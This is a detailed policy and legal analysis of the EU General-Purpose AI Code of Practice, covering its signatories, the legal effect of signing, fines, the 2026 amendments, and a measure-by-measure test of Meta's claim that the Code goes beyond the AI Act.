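The newsletter on the Signatory Taskforce reported 29 signatories in February 2026, which matches the April figure once xAI is included. Re-inventa replaced Re-AuditIA in the alphabetical list, and the similar names suggest they may be the same business.

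No large developer left when the number of signatories fell from 28 to 21. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI appear in every version of the list, so the drop does not mean that major companies now agreed with Meta.

The European Commission published the shorter list without explanation. The eight companies that disappeared from it between April and August 2026 may have withdrawn, as the rules allow. Or the Commission may have removed them because only current or potential providers of general-purpose models can sign. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, and some of their names sound more like those of advisory or legal businesses. Some may also remain signatories but no longer agree to be listed publicly.

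The timing makes withdrawal or removal more likely, since the names disappeared in the months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Until then, a small firm risked little by appearing beside Google and OpenAI. Once enforcement was near, a firm without a general-purpose model had little reason to keep a commitment about such models, and the AI Office had good reason to list only companies it supervised.

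The original total of 26 therefore probably overstated how many model developers had accepted the Code. For the same reason, the drop to 21 is less of a decline than it looks. Few companies build general-purpose models, so the list was always going to be short. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, but that code is also open to businesses that only use generative AI.

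Which companies signed also matters more than how many. As the newsletter noted in February, the signatories include most providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, with Meta and the Chinese developers as the notable exceptions. The following table compares the main developers. Its last column refers to July 2025, when most of them decided whether to sign. Meta has since kept its most advanced models closed.

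| Company | Chapters signed | Stated objection | Leading models open-weight in July 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All three | Departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets | No |
| Mistral | All three | Wanted a two-year pause in the AI Act | Some; Mistral Medium 3 was closed |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Copyright rules overreach; other parts harm innovation | No |
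| OpenAI | All three | None reported | No |
| Anthropic | All three | None reported | No |
| Microsoft | All three | The AI Act is complex and needs simplifying | Only its small Phi models |
| Meta | None | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the AI Act | Yes |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | None | None reported | Mostly |

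## What a signature gives a company, and what it leaves uncertain

When the Code came out, the European Commission promised signatories "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways. Kaplan, by contrast, said the Code created legal uncertainty. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* linked the Commission's promise to companies' complaints that EU digital rules are too burdensome.

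In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) called adherence to the Code "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". The Commission reasons that signatories know in advance which measures the regulator wants and do not have to argue that these are the right ones. It added that signatories earn more trust from the Commission and others because they are open about what they do.

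The Commission was comparing the Code with other ways of complying, since no provider can opt out of the Act itself. Following the Code could be laborious, as Bitkom expected, and still take a company less work than refusing to sign.

### Supervision of signatories

If a provider signs the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the provider follows it. For example, if a signatory releases a new model with systemic risk, the AI Office would start by comparing the company's safety framework and its report on the model with the Safety and Security chapter. If the documents are consistent with the chapter, the office has little reason to ask whether the chapter is good enough, because the Commission and the AI Board have each published an assessment that the Code is adequate. A company that has not signed must first explain why its own measures satisfy the Act, and the Commission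 has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information.

But the adequacy assessment covers only the Code, so no company can use it as proof that its own conduct is lawful. The AI Office has the same powers over signatories as over everyone else, including the power to fine them. A business that builds on a signatory's model can file a complaint that the developer has infringed the Act.

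The Commission's promise to focus on the Code is in its guidelines, which are not binding. If the Commission fined a company that had followed the Code faithfully, the company could reasonably argue that it had relied on the Commission's public assurances, but it would have to do so in court.

Signing probably saves less paperwork than promised. Under the guidelines, the AI Office expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it has signed. A signatory mainly avoids having to design and defend its own method of compliance. This helps a small developer more than a company like Meta, which can afford the lawyers and engineers to do that work.

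### Fines

Article 101 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. It can also fine a provider that fails to answer a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not on this list, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory for that alone.

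When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to take into account commitments that the company made in a code of practice. The article does not specify whether those commitments should lower the fine. The Commission's guidelines say that it "may" treat them as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, so even a company that implements all of them is not guaranteed a reduction. Because the guidelines refer to commitments that the company has implemented, a company that signs and then does nothing has no claim to a lower fine.

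Even a small reduction in a fine could save a large company a lot of money. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the 3% ceiling on fines is €3 billion, so a 10% reduction from that maximum would save €300 million. But the Commission has not committed to any percentage.

Article 101 might also allow the Commission to treat a public promise as an aggravating circumstance if the company later drops the promised safeguard, since that may look worse than never having promised it. The guidelines mention only mitigation, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

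### Leniency in the first year

In its answers on signing, the European Commission also acknowledged that early signatories might need time to implement the whole Code, for example the cybersecurity measures. It said that if a signatory did not implement everything immediately, the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider that it had broken its commitments. The office would assume good faith and help the company catch up.

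The leniency was of limited value because the Commission could not fine anybody under these rules before 2 August 2026. It probably mattered more for the working relationship with the AI Office, since a company that had openly discussed its early gaps was less likely to face a dispute about them later. According to the European Commission, the AI Office would support providers in general, though "especially" signatories.

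The Commission set no end date for this leniency, but justified it on the grounds that the Code had only just come out. By December 2026 the Code was 17 months old, and a signatory with large gaps would find that excuse hard to use.

### The Signatory Taskforce

According to the European Commission, signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which has rules of procedure and a public list of members. Without such a forum, two companies could interpret the same measure differently and not know which interpretation the AI Office preferred.

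A company with a seat on the taskforce can hear how the AI Office understands a term and argue for a different reading, possibly before it has spent much money on following the wrong one. A seat is worth more if the Code is vague, so a company that worries about vague terms, as Meta apparently did, has a particular reason to want it. But the company would be one of about twenty in a forum that its regulator chairs, and neither the taskforce nor the AI Office can settle what the Act means.

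### An approved code and a harmonised standard

The Code gives weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard would. If a company follows a standard, the law presumes it complies, and the regulator has to show otherwise. A company that follows the Code may only "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can still find the demonstration insufficient.

| | The Code | A harmonised standard |
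|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | European standardisation organisations |
| Effect of following it | The company can use it to demonstrate compliance | The law presumes compliance with the duties it covers |
| How long it has this effect | Until a harmonised standard is published | While the standard remains in force |

The Code's objectives, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, include a warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code is a useful guide to best practice but "does not provide legal certainty".

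The firm is right if certainty means a guarantee. But the Commission promised only more certainty than other methods offer, and evidence can make a favourable result more likely without guaranteeing it. A harmonised standard would not give complete certainty either, because a regulator can rebut the presumption it creates.

The Code is also temporary, because standards are to replace it. If those standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission may write common specifications itself, according to the guidelines. A company that builds its procedures around the Code may later have to adapt them to a standard with different requirements. The Act reduces this risk somewhat by requiring the AI Office to encourage revisions of the Code in light of emerging standards, so the Code and the standards should stay similar.

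A company might prefer to wait for a standard, which would give it firmer protection than the Code. But it still has to comply with the AI Act in the meantime, so waiting is a reason to refuse the Code only if the company is confident in its own method of complying.

### The amendments of 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It kept the basic terms for signatories. Articles 53 and 55 still let providers rely on a code until a standard exists, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

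According to Recital 41 of the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026), the EU deleted the clause on general validity from Article 56 because formal approval of codes of practice by an implementing act was not strictly necessary. The recital reasons that the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

This is a modest description of a text that the Commission had promoted a year earlier as a source of legal certainty. It did not take away any right that signatories were already using, because the Commission had assessed the Code as adequate without adopting an implementing act. But it ended the possibility that the Code would later gain firmer status.

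Recital 41 also reduces an ambiguity in the Act. Articles 53 and 55 require companies that do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Before the amendments, Article 56 used the word "approve" only for the implementing act, which the Commission never adopted for this Code. A lawyer could therefore have argued that no approved code existed and that signatories also had to prove compliance in another way. The recital makes this reading much harder to defend, because it says providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. For models with systemic risk, the recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with authorised representatives, but the drafters presumably meant Article 55(2).

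The deletion removed one way the Commission might have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it, such as Meta. But the Commission can still write binding common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

### Revisions and unclear terms

The Commission must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in its favourable opinion of August 2025 that the Code might need adapting. New technology, new risks or experience with the rules could lead to an update. The first two-year review is due by summer 2027. The AI Office can also issue guidance on the Code's concepts without changing the text.

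A signatory can decline to sign an updated version of the code, but it is unclear whether it could then keep relying on the old one. If the Commission assessed the new text as adequate partly because the old one had become outdated, still following the old text would be weak evidence of compliance. In practice, a signatory may have to accept the revision or find its own way to comply.

Some of the Code's terms also need interpreting. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters had removed detail about systemic-risk frameworks from the final version and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might hope companies will agree on the details, but found "a lack of clarity" for now.

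Kaplan complained both that the Code was uncertain and that it demanded too much, and these complaints are in tension. A longer list of exact requirements would have made the Code more certain, but it would also have looked more like overreach. Industry groups had criticised some measures as too prescriptive, and the text is vague partly because it was made more flexible. Meta could consistently object to both if it thought some measures were too vague and others went too far, but Kaplan did not identify any measures of either kind.

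Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter is a good example of the problem. It concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and it has three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires the company to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The company must describe the allocation in its safety framework.
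- Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, so that these people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way.

On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest". The measure's terms come from corporate risk management. Roughly, one group supervises, another manages the risk, a third supports and checks the managers, and a fourth gives independent assurance that the system works. Each developer has to fit these roles to its own structure, which may look very different.

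The report uses the methods that lawyers apply to legislation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the measure. It also draws on two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It compares the three measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for implementation, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

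The report partly supports Kaplan's complaint. The Commission published this explanation after signatories had promised to follow Commitment 8, and after the AI Office had been able to enforce the underlying duties for almost three months. A company that signed in July 2025 could not have been sure which ways of allocating the four roles would be acceptable.

However, Article 55 is even less specific, and does not mention who should be responsible for managing systemic risks or what resources they need. A company that has not signed does not have to work out what Measure 8.1 means, but it still has to organise its risk management and persuade the Commission that the result is adequate. A signatory could also usually correct a mistake over Measure 8.1 easily, by reassigning a role or rewriting part of its framework. The report now gives signatories a checklist that makes such mistakes less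 likely. Other companies can read it too, but it explains a commitment they have not made.

### The courts

The Court of Justice has the final say and can depart from both the Code and the guidelines. It also has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The Court could therefore remove or increase a signatory's discount on a fine.

The Code gives even less protection in copyright disputes, because the opponent is often a rightsholder and the case may depend on copyright law instead of the AI Act. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* pointed out that following the Code does not guarantee compliance with EU copyright rules. A developer could implement the whole Copyright chapter and still lose a lawsuit over its training data. Meta was already fighting such lawsuits in the United States, so signing the Code could not have removed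 one of its larger legal risks.

### Whether signing adds legal exposure

Kaplan's argument implies that signing makes a company's legal position worse. This is most plausible for commitments that go beyond what the Act requires. If CCIA Europe is right that the Act does not require a procedure for copyright complaints, the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for neglecting its procedure. But the AI Office might take the neglect as a sign that the company has not put any of its copyright policy into practice.

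Signing adds much less exposure for commitments that only spell out a duty in the Act. A signatory that skipped an important test might find it hard to deny negligence, because it had agreed in writing that the test was appropriate. But a company that refused to sign could not easily claim ignorance of what careful developers do either, because it would also have known about the Code, and the Commission expects it to explain how its own measures compare.

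The right to withdraw also limits a signatory's exposure. The Commission attached no penalty or notice period to withdrawal in its answers on signing. A company that withdraws loses the easier way of showing compliance and must then defend its own measures. It cannot take back documents the AI Office already has, and it is unclear whether the Commission could still consider the company's earlier commitments when setting a fine.

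Much of the uncertainty therefore exists whether or not a company signs, because the Act's text is short and courts have yet to interpret it. Signing makes it easier to predict how the AI Office will judge a company's evidence, but it adds some doubts about the meaning and future of the Code. For most large developers, the added predictability probably outweighs these doubts, so legal uncertainty is a reason for them to sign.

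A company could reasonably decline to sign for this reason if it trusts its own method of compliance, expects to challenge the Commission's interpretation in court, or believes that important commitments go beyond the Act. Meta may have been such a company. Kaplan stated the last of these beliefs most strongly, but whether it is correct depends on what the individual measures require.

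## Whether the Code asks for more than the AI Act

Testing Kaplan's claim of overreach requires comparing the Code's full final text with the AI Act. Some measures restate what the Act already requires. Some make a general duty specific, for example by turning "without undue delay" into a number of days. Others add steps that a company could skip and still comply with the Act as written.

Kaplan's claim is supported only where the Code adds to the Act's duties, not where it fills in details of how to perform them. The two can be hard to tell apart. A fair test is whether a company could fully perform the Act's duty without taking any step of the kind the Code requires. A company has to report an incident by some date, so a reporting deadline is a detail. But it can have a copyright policy without running a complaints desk, so requiring a desk is an addition.

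### Transparency

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) asks signatories to document each model, pass on the relevant information and keep the records accurate and secure. It provides a Model Documentation Form, though signatories can use their own documents instead. For each item, the form shows whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build products on the model).

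Annex XII of the Act lists eleven items that downstream providers must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its licence, the largest input it accepts and the origin of its training data. The Code's form covers nearly the same items.

In one place, the Code asks for less than the Act. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine its size. The form gives them only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion, and only the AI Office gets the more precise figure. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, one of the industry papers on the second draft, had asked for bands instead of exact counts, so the industry got part of what it wanted.

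Annex XI lists what the AI Office can demand. According to an excerpt published by the compliance firm Prighter, the list includes the amount and provenance of the training data, methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias, the computation and time spent on training, and the model's energy consumption. The form has fields for all of this, mostly for short descriptions. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process.

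The form goes further than the annex in a few small ways. It asks for evidence that a copy of the model is authentic, where such evidence exists. It also asks how much computation the finished model needs for a benchmark task. The drafters explain in a footnote that a model's energy consumption includes the energy for running it, and that computation is the part of this that depends only on the model. A company could reply that the annex covers development and so means only the energy for training. *Key opportunities*, the other industry paper on the second draft, had asked the drafters to remove the computation figure, but they kept it.

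These extras may fall within the Act, because Annex XI sets only a minimum. The file must contain "at least" the listed information, as appropriate to the model's size and risk profile (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*).

The chapter also requires signatories to answer a downstream provider's request for further information, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The Act requires providers to give downstream providers the information they need, but sets no deadline for answering requests. It already requires authorised representatives of foreign providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. The Code encourages signatories to publish the documents but does not require it.

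The Transparency chapter offers almost no support for Kaplan's claim, because a company that refuses to sign the chapter still has to compile nearly the same documentation under the AI Act.

### Copyright

The final Copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out five measures for meeting the duty in Article 53(1)(c) to have a copyright policy. The law firm Slaughter and May counted eleven measures in the second draft and six in the third.

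Under the least controversial measure, companies write the policy down in a single document and make somebody responsible for it. The law firm Freshfields thought that covering every model in one document might be awkward for companies with many versions, while Paul, Weiss considered the requirement fairly loose. Either way, the measure adds little to a legal duty to have a policy.

Signatories promise that their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, will not get around paywalls or other technical protections. This measure restates existing copyright law. EU law has protected such barriers since 2001, and its exception for text and data mining covers only material the company has lawful access to.

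Signatories must also keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The EU is to publish links to the official lists, so companies do not have to judge which sites count. This makes the condition of lawful access concrete, since pirated copies are unlikely to meet it. The measure is slightly broader than the condition because it also excludes any lawful material on those sites.

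The AI Act already requires companies to use state-of-the-art technology to respect copyright holders' reservations of rights. The Code adds only a detail by naming the most common tool, robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want crawlers to visit.

The commitment to obey other machine-readable signals is more open-ended. It covers signals that standards bodies have adopted, as well as state-of-the-art signals that rightsholders widely use and that have won general agreement in EU-level discussions. CCIA Europe was therefore partly right to complain about vague processes for new opt-outs. But the final text only encourages signatories to join those discussions, and commits them to respect the outcome. The Act's reference to the state of the art also implies that the duty will change with technology.

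CCIA Europe's complaint about search engines is weaker. The Code only encourages companies with a search engine to ensure that websites do not lose their place in the search index for refusing to let their content be used for AI training. A signatory can decline without breaking a commitment.

The Code more clearly goes beyond the Act by requiring signatories to publish information about their crawlers and notify rightsholders automatically when that information changes. The Act requires companies to have a copyright policy but not to publish it. Rightsholders need the crawler information in practice because a website's owner must know a particular crawler's name to block it in a robots.txt file.

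Signatories commit to using proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material. They must also forbid copyright-infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers objected to the third draft's version of this measure in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He argued that neither the Act nor the 2019 copyright directive contains such requirements, and that the directive covers a provider's own liability, not responsibility for what others do with its model.

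Ebers's argument is stronger for some products than for others. The Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole, and mentions data mining only as one important part. If a company's own chatbot prints most of a protected novel, the company may have infringed copyright, so a safeguard against such output is a specific way to meet the general duty. If another business built the chatbot on the company's model, the safeguard has less to do with the company's own compliance. The Code requires the safeguard in both cases.

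Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints from them about broken commitments under the copyright chapter. Signatories must handle these complaints carefully and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. CCIA Europe was right to call this an addition to the Act. Even if a good copyright policy needs some way to discover its failures, an internal audit could serve that purpose.

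None of the additions in this chapter looks very expensive for a company of Meta's size. The cost of the complaints procedure depends on how many rightsholders use it, but the company can reject repetitive complaints. The commitment on future opt-out signals could become more costly, but it also has the firmer basis in the Act.

### Safety and Security

The difference in length is greatest for the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four duties in short points, while the chapter has ten commitments and four appendices. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. That does not show that the Code goes beyond the law, as Kaplan claimed, because a law can also require more than companies already do.

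**Named risks.** The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains four risks that every signatory must assess for a model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Article 55 lists none of these, but the drafters were following Article 56, which requires the AI Office to aim for codes that identify the type and nature of systemic risks.

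Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing the risks of its models. For each of the four named risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards required at each tier. It may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria. The company chooses its own tiers but has to define them in advance, which CSET regards as critical because the company then cannot loosen them just before a release.

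Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risks, but it doesn't mention a written plan or a point at which they must stop. Still, nobody can manage large risks systematically without some plan, and the topics Article 56 lists for a code include procedures for managing systemic risks and their documentation. Most of the Code's framework is therefore a concrete version of the legal duty.

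A few elements have a weaker basis in the Act. For example, the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, even though that model may not exist yet. The measure on a healthy risk culture is also hard to trace to the wording of Article 55.

Before releasing a model, signatories prepare a Model Report that justifies their conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. The report includes the results of each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. Signatories normally send the report to the AI Office by the day of release, but the Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. A company must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

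Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 mentions a report before release. Article 56(5) provides some basis for one, since it requires the AI Office to aim for regular reports from participants in a code on their work, but the Act leaves the timing and content of those reports open.

Parts of the report go beyond the model the company is about to release. The report must describe in general terms the techniques and assets the company plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It must also cover developments that materially change the risk landscape, which may include new architectures or more efficient training methods. Regulators could use this information to prepare for new dangers, and Article 55 does mention risks from development. But a company could assess and mitigate the risks of its current model without disclosing its plans for the next one. The Code therefore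 adds to the Act here, and the information is sensitive for a leading developer even though the AI Office must keep it confidential.

**Outside evaluators.** Besides evaluating a model itself, a company must have independent experts evaluate it, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

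Ebers's first example of overreach in the third draft was its requirement for external evaluation, which the final text kept. Article 55 of the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing but does not specify who must carry them out. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing, whereas the Code makes it the normal rule.

The rule makes sense because a company has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe. But a company with excellent internal testers could meet every requirement of Article 55 without bringing in outside testers. This measure supports Kaplan's claim more than any other in the Code.

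**Incident reports.** The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental-rights law

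Three of these deadlines resemble those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems. The five-day deadline is different because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet harmed anybody, a signatory would have to report the theft, while a company bound only by the Act could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The deadlines themselves are details, but requiring reports of cybersecurity breaches partly adds to what the Act requires.

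**Security.** Article 55 of the Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Under the Code, a company defines which attackers it will protect its models against, and must include insiders and criminal or other non-state groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Its appendix lists safeguards such as encryption, background checks and restricted access, many of which a company may replace with others that achieve the same purpose.

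The Code's security measures set out the legal duty in Article 55 of the AI Act in more detail, but they are milder in one respect. The Code exempts a model from these measures if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download, and Article 55 has no such exemption.

### The drafters' defence

The drafters could reply that the Act deliberately leaves the details to a code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office must aim under Article 56 for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and include commitments or measures and, where appropriate, performance indicators. A code that only repeated the Act would not have done this. The words "at least" also suggest that a code may go beyond the legal minimum, so additions are not necessarily improper.

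The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Act's provisions were their main guide. They wanted each measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, and specific enough for companies to understand how to meet it. The safety chapter of the final Code recognises that a company may find a more efficient method with equal or better results, and that this should count as progress.

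No draft of the Code appeared without prior coordination with the Commission, according to *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, a Goethe University article about Alexander Peukert, one of the two lawyers who led the work on copyright. The experts are therefore unlikely to have simply written their own preferences into the text. They may still have gone beyond the Act if the Commission itself wanted more than the Act requires.

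The adequacy assessment also does not prove that the Code asks for no more than the Act. Under Article 56, the assessors check whether a code covers the obligations in the Act, so a code that covered them all and added others could still pass.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Samuel Carey (2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. If so, it is hard to show that any sensible safety measure falls outside the duty to mitigate such risks. This vagueness helps the drafters, but it also weakens their defence, since almost any measure could pass as a mere detail of that duty.

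Critics also doubt that the additions are really voluntary. Ebers expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act, even though it is voluntary in theory. CSET, which is much friendlier to the Code, called it a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from companies using other methods. If the AI Office treated every difference between the Code and a company's own measures as a failing, outside evaluation, which legislators never voted to require, would become compulsory in practice.

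Ebers also made a constitutional argument, which has lost most of its force. He assumed that the Commission would approve the Code by an implementing act, which may not add to the law it implements. The Commission never adopted such an act for this Code. The practical concern remains, but it depends on how the AI Office behaves.

### The criticism that the Code is too weak

Other participants wanted the Code to require more. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, took part in the copyright working group and criticised the earlier drafts. For rightsholders, the most important measure dropped between the third draft and the final text concerned datasets that others had collected.

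*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) asked a company using a dataset that someone else had crawled to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler had obeyed robots.txt. The company could check the supplier's website or ask the supplier. The final Code contains only a reminder that copyright law still applies to such data.

If a third party scrapes a website that refuses AI training in its robots.txt file, a signatory can still train on the resulting dataset without breaking a specific commitment on crawling. Article 53(1)(c) makes no exception for data from third parties, so the Code now gives less guidance than the legal duty requires. Ebers had cited the same measure as an example of overreach, and the drafters could not have satisfied both sides.

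The other changes to the copyright rules did not all favour developers, as a comparison of the two texts shows:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No specific commitment |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites with no substantial legitimate uses | Exclude sites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
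| Opt-out signals other than robots.txt | Best efforts to identify and respect them | Identify and respect them, if they are technically implementable |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards to prevent infringement |
| Complaints | Accept them, but with no stated duty to act | Act on them carefully and within a reasonable time |

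The law firm William Fry saw the stricter wording on pirate sites as part of a shift from a voluntary promise to a "quasi-regulatory framework". The drafters removed one obligation that mattered greatly to rightsholders but strengthened several others, so the claim that lobbying simply weakened the copyright rules is too broad.

The safety rules have also been criticized as too soft. CSET regretted that signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outsiders will therefore struggle to check whether a company is following its own plan. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* had criticized the second draft's much broader publication requirements, so the industry appears to have won this argument. The final Code requires less publication than CSET wanted, but no less than the Act, which does not require companies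 to publish safety reports.

According to *Key opportunities*, the second draft also called for companies to commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours and to report on their adherence every six months. The final text calls for adequate staff and a yearly assessment of the framework. Both changes make the Code less rigid, but they also make it harder to prove that a company has failed to comply.

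The members of the European Parliament who complained about the third draft were worried about fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly addresses their concern. Signatories must consider risks to both when they identify systemic risks, but only the four named risks automatically count as systemic. A company can consider its model's effect on elections, conclude that the risk is not systemic, and do nothing more about it unless the effect falls under harmful manipulation. Leading members of the Parliament later accepted the final Code as a compromise that kept the core protections.

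The rule on reference models is a less obvious weakness. A new model can avoid outside evaluation before release if it is no riskier than a safe reference model. A model already on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference, even though it never went through the Code's full risk assessment. The company must only know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which is a much lower standard. Article 55 has no such provision.

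### How much of Meta's claim stands

| Measure | Basis in the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Annexes XI and XII | Mostly restates the Act |
| Answers to downstream providers within 14 days | Article 53(1)(b), with no deadline | Makes a duty concrete |
| Written copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Restates the Act |
| No circumvention of paywalls | Article 53(1)(c) and existing copyright law | Restates the law |
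| Exclusion of pirate sites | Condition of lawful access in copyright law | Makes a duty concrete |
| Respect for robots.txt and other signals | Article 53(1)(c) | Makes a duty concrete |
| Public information about crawlers | None | Adds to the Act |
| Safeguards against infringing outputs | General duty to have a copyright policy | Concrete for a company's own products, disputed for others |
| Complaints procedure | None | Adds to the Act |
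| Four named systemic risks | Articles 55(1)(b) and 56(2)(c) | Makes a duty concrete |
| Safety and Security Framework | Articles 55(1)(b) and 56(2)(d) | Mostly makes a duty concrete |
| Model Report before release | Partly Article 56(5) | Adds in part, especially on future plans |
| Independent outside evaluators | Optional under recital 114 | Adds to the Act |
| Deadlines for incident reports | Article 55(1)(c) | Makes a duty concrete, but adds cybersecurity breaches |
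| Security goal | Article 55(1)(d) | Makes a duty concrete |

Kaplan was right that the Code contains measures with no clear basis in the Act, but there are few of them. At most two can fairly be said to go "far beyond" the Act: external evaluation and the disclosure of future plans. Both are in the Safety and Security chapter, so overreach is a respectable reason to refuse that chapter. Meta also refused the other two, but overreach is a weak reason to refuse the Copyright chapter and hardly a reason to refuse the Transparency chapter.

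The Court of Justice could settle the disputes over these measures if a suitable case reached it. For example, the Commission might fine a company that had tested a model only with its own staff, and the company might appeal. The Court would then have to decide whether an adequate evaluation under Article 55 requires outside testers. Other court rulings could clarify how far a developer is responsible for infringing outputs from products that other businesses build on its model.

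A harmonised standard could make some of these disputes less important. If it allowed internal testing, a company could be presumed compliant by following it and ignore the Code's rule on outside evaluators. If it required outside testing, companies could still try to prove compliance another way, but they would find it harder to argue that the Code's drafters invented the requirement. The AI Office may answer the question of outside testing sooner, when it decides whether to accept the safety measures of a company that has not signed and does not use outside evaluators.

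## What a company that has not signed must do to show compliance

Under the AI Act, providers that do not adhere to an approved code or comply with a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". A company outside the Code makes this case to the Commission's AI Office. The rule appears in almost the same words in Article 53(4), covering the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2), covering the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

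### What the Act requires

Article 53(4) makes the company responsible for showing that it complies, so a company with good safety practices and poor records could still fail to do so. The Commission might treat failure to explain how the company complies as an infringement in itself, because Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act's "relevant provisions" and Article 53(4) is arguably one of them.

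The Act does not define "adequate". The natural reading is that a company's measures must be good enough to fulfil the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They may differ completely from those in the Code if the company can show that they work. But the Act does not prescribe a format for the demonstration, set a deadline for the Commission's assessment or provide for a certificate. The company may therefore sell a model for years without learning whether the Commission finds its measures adequate.

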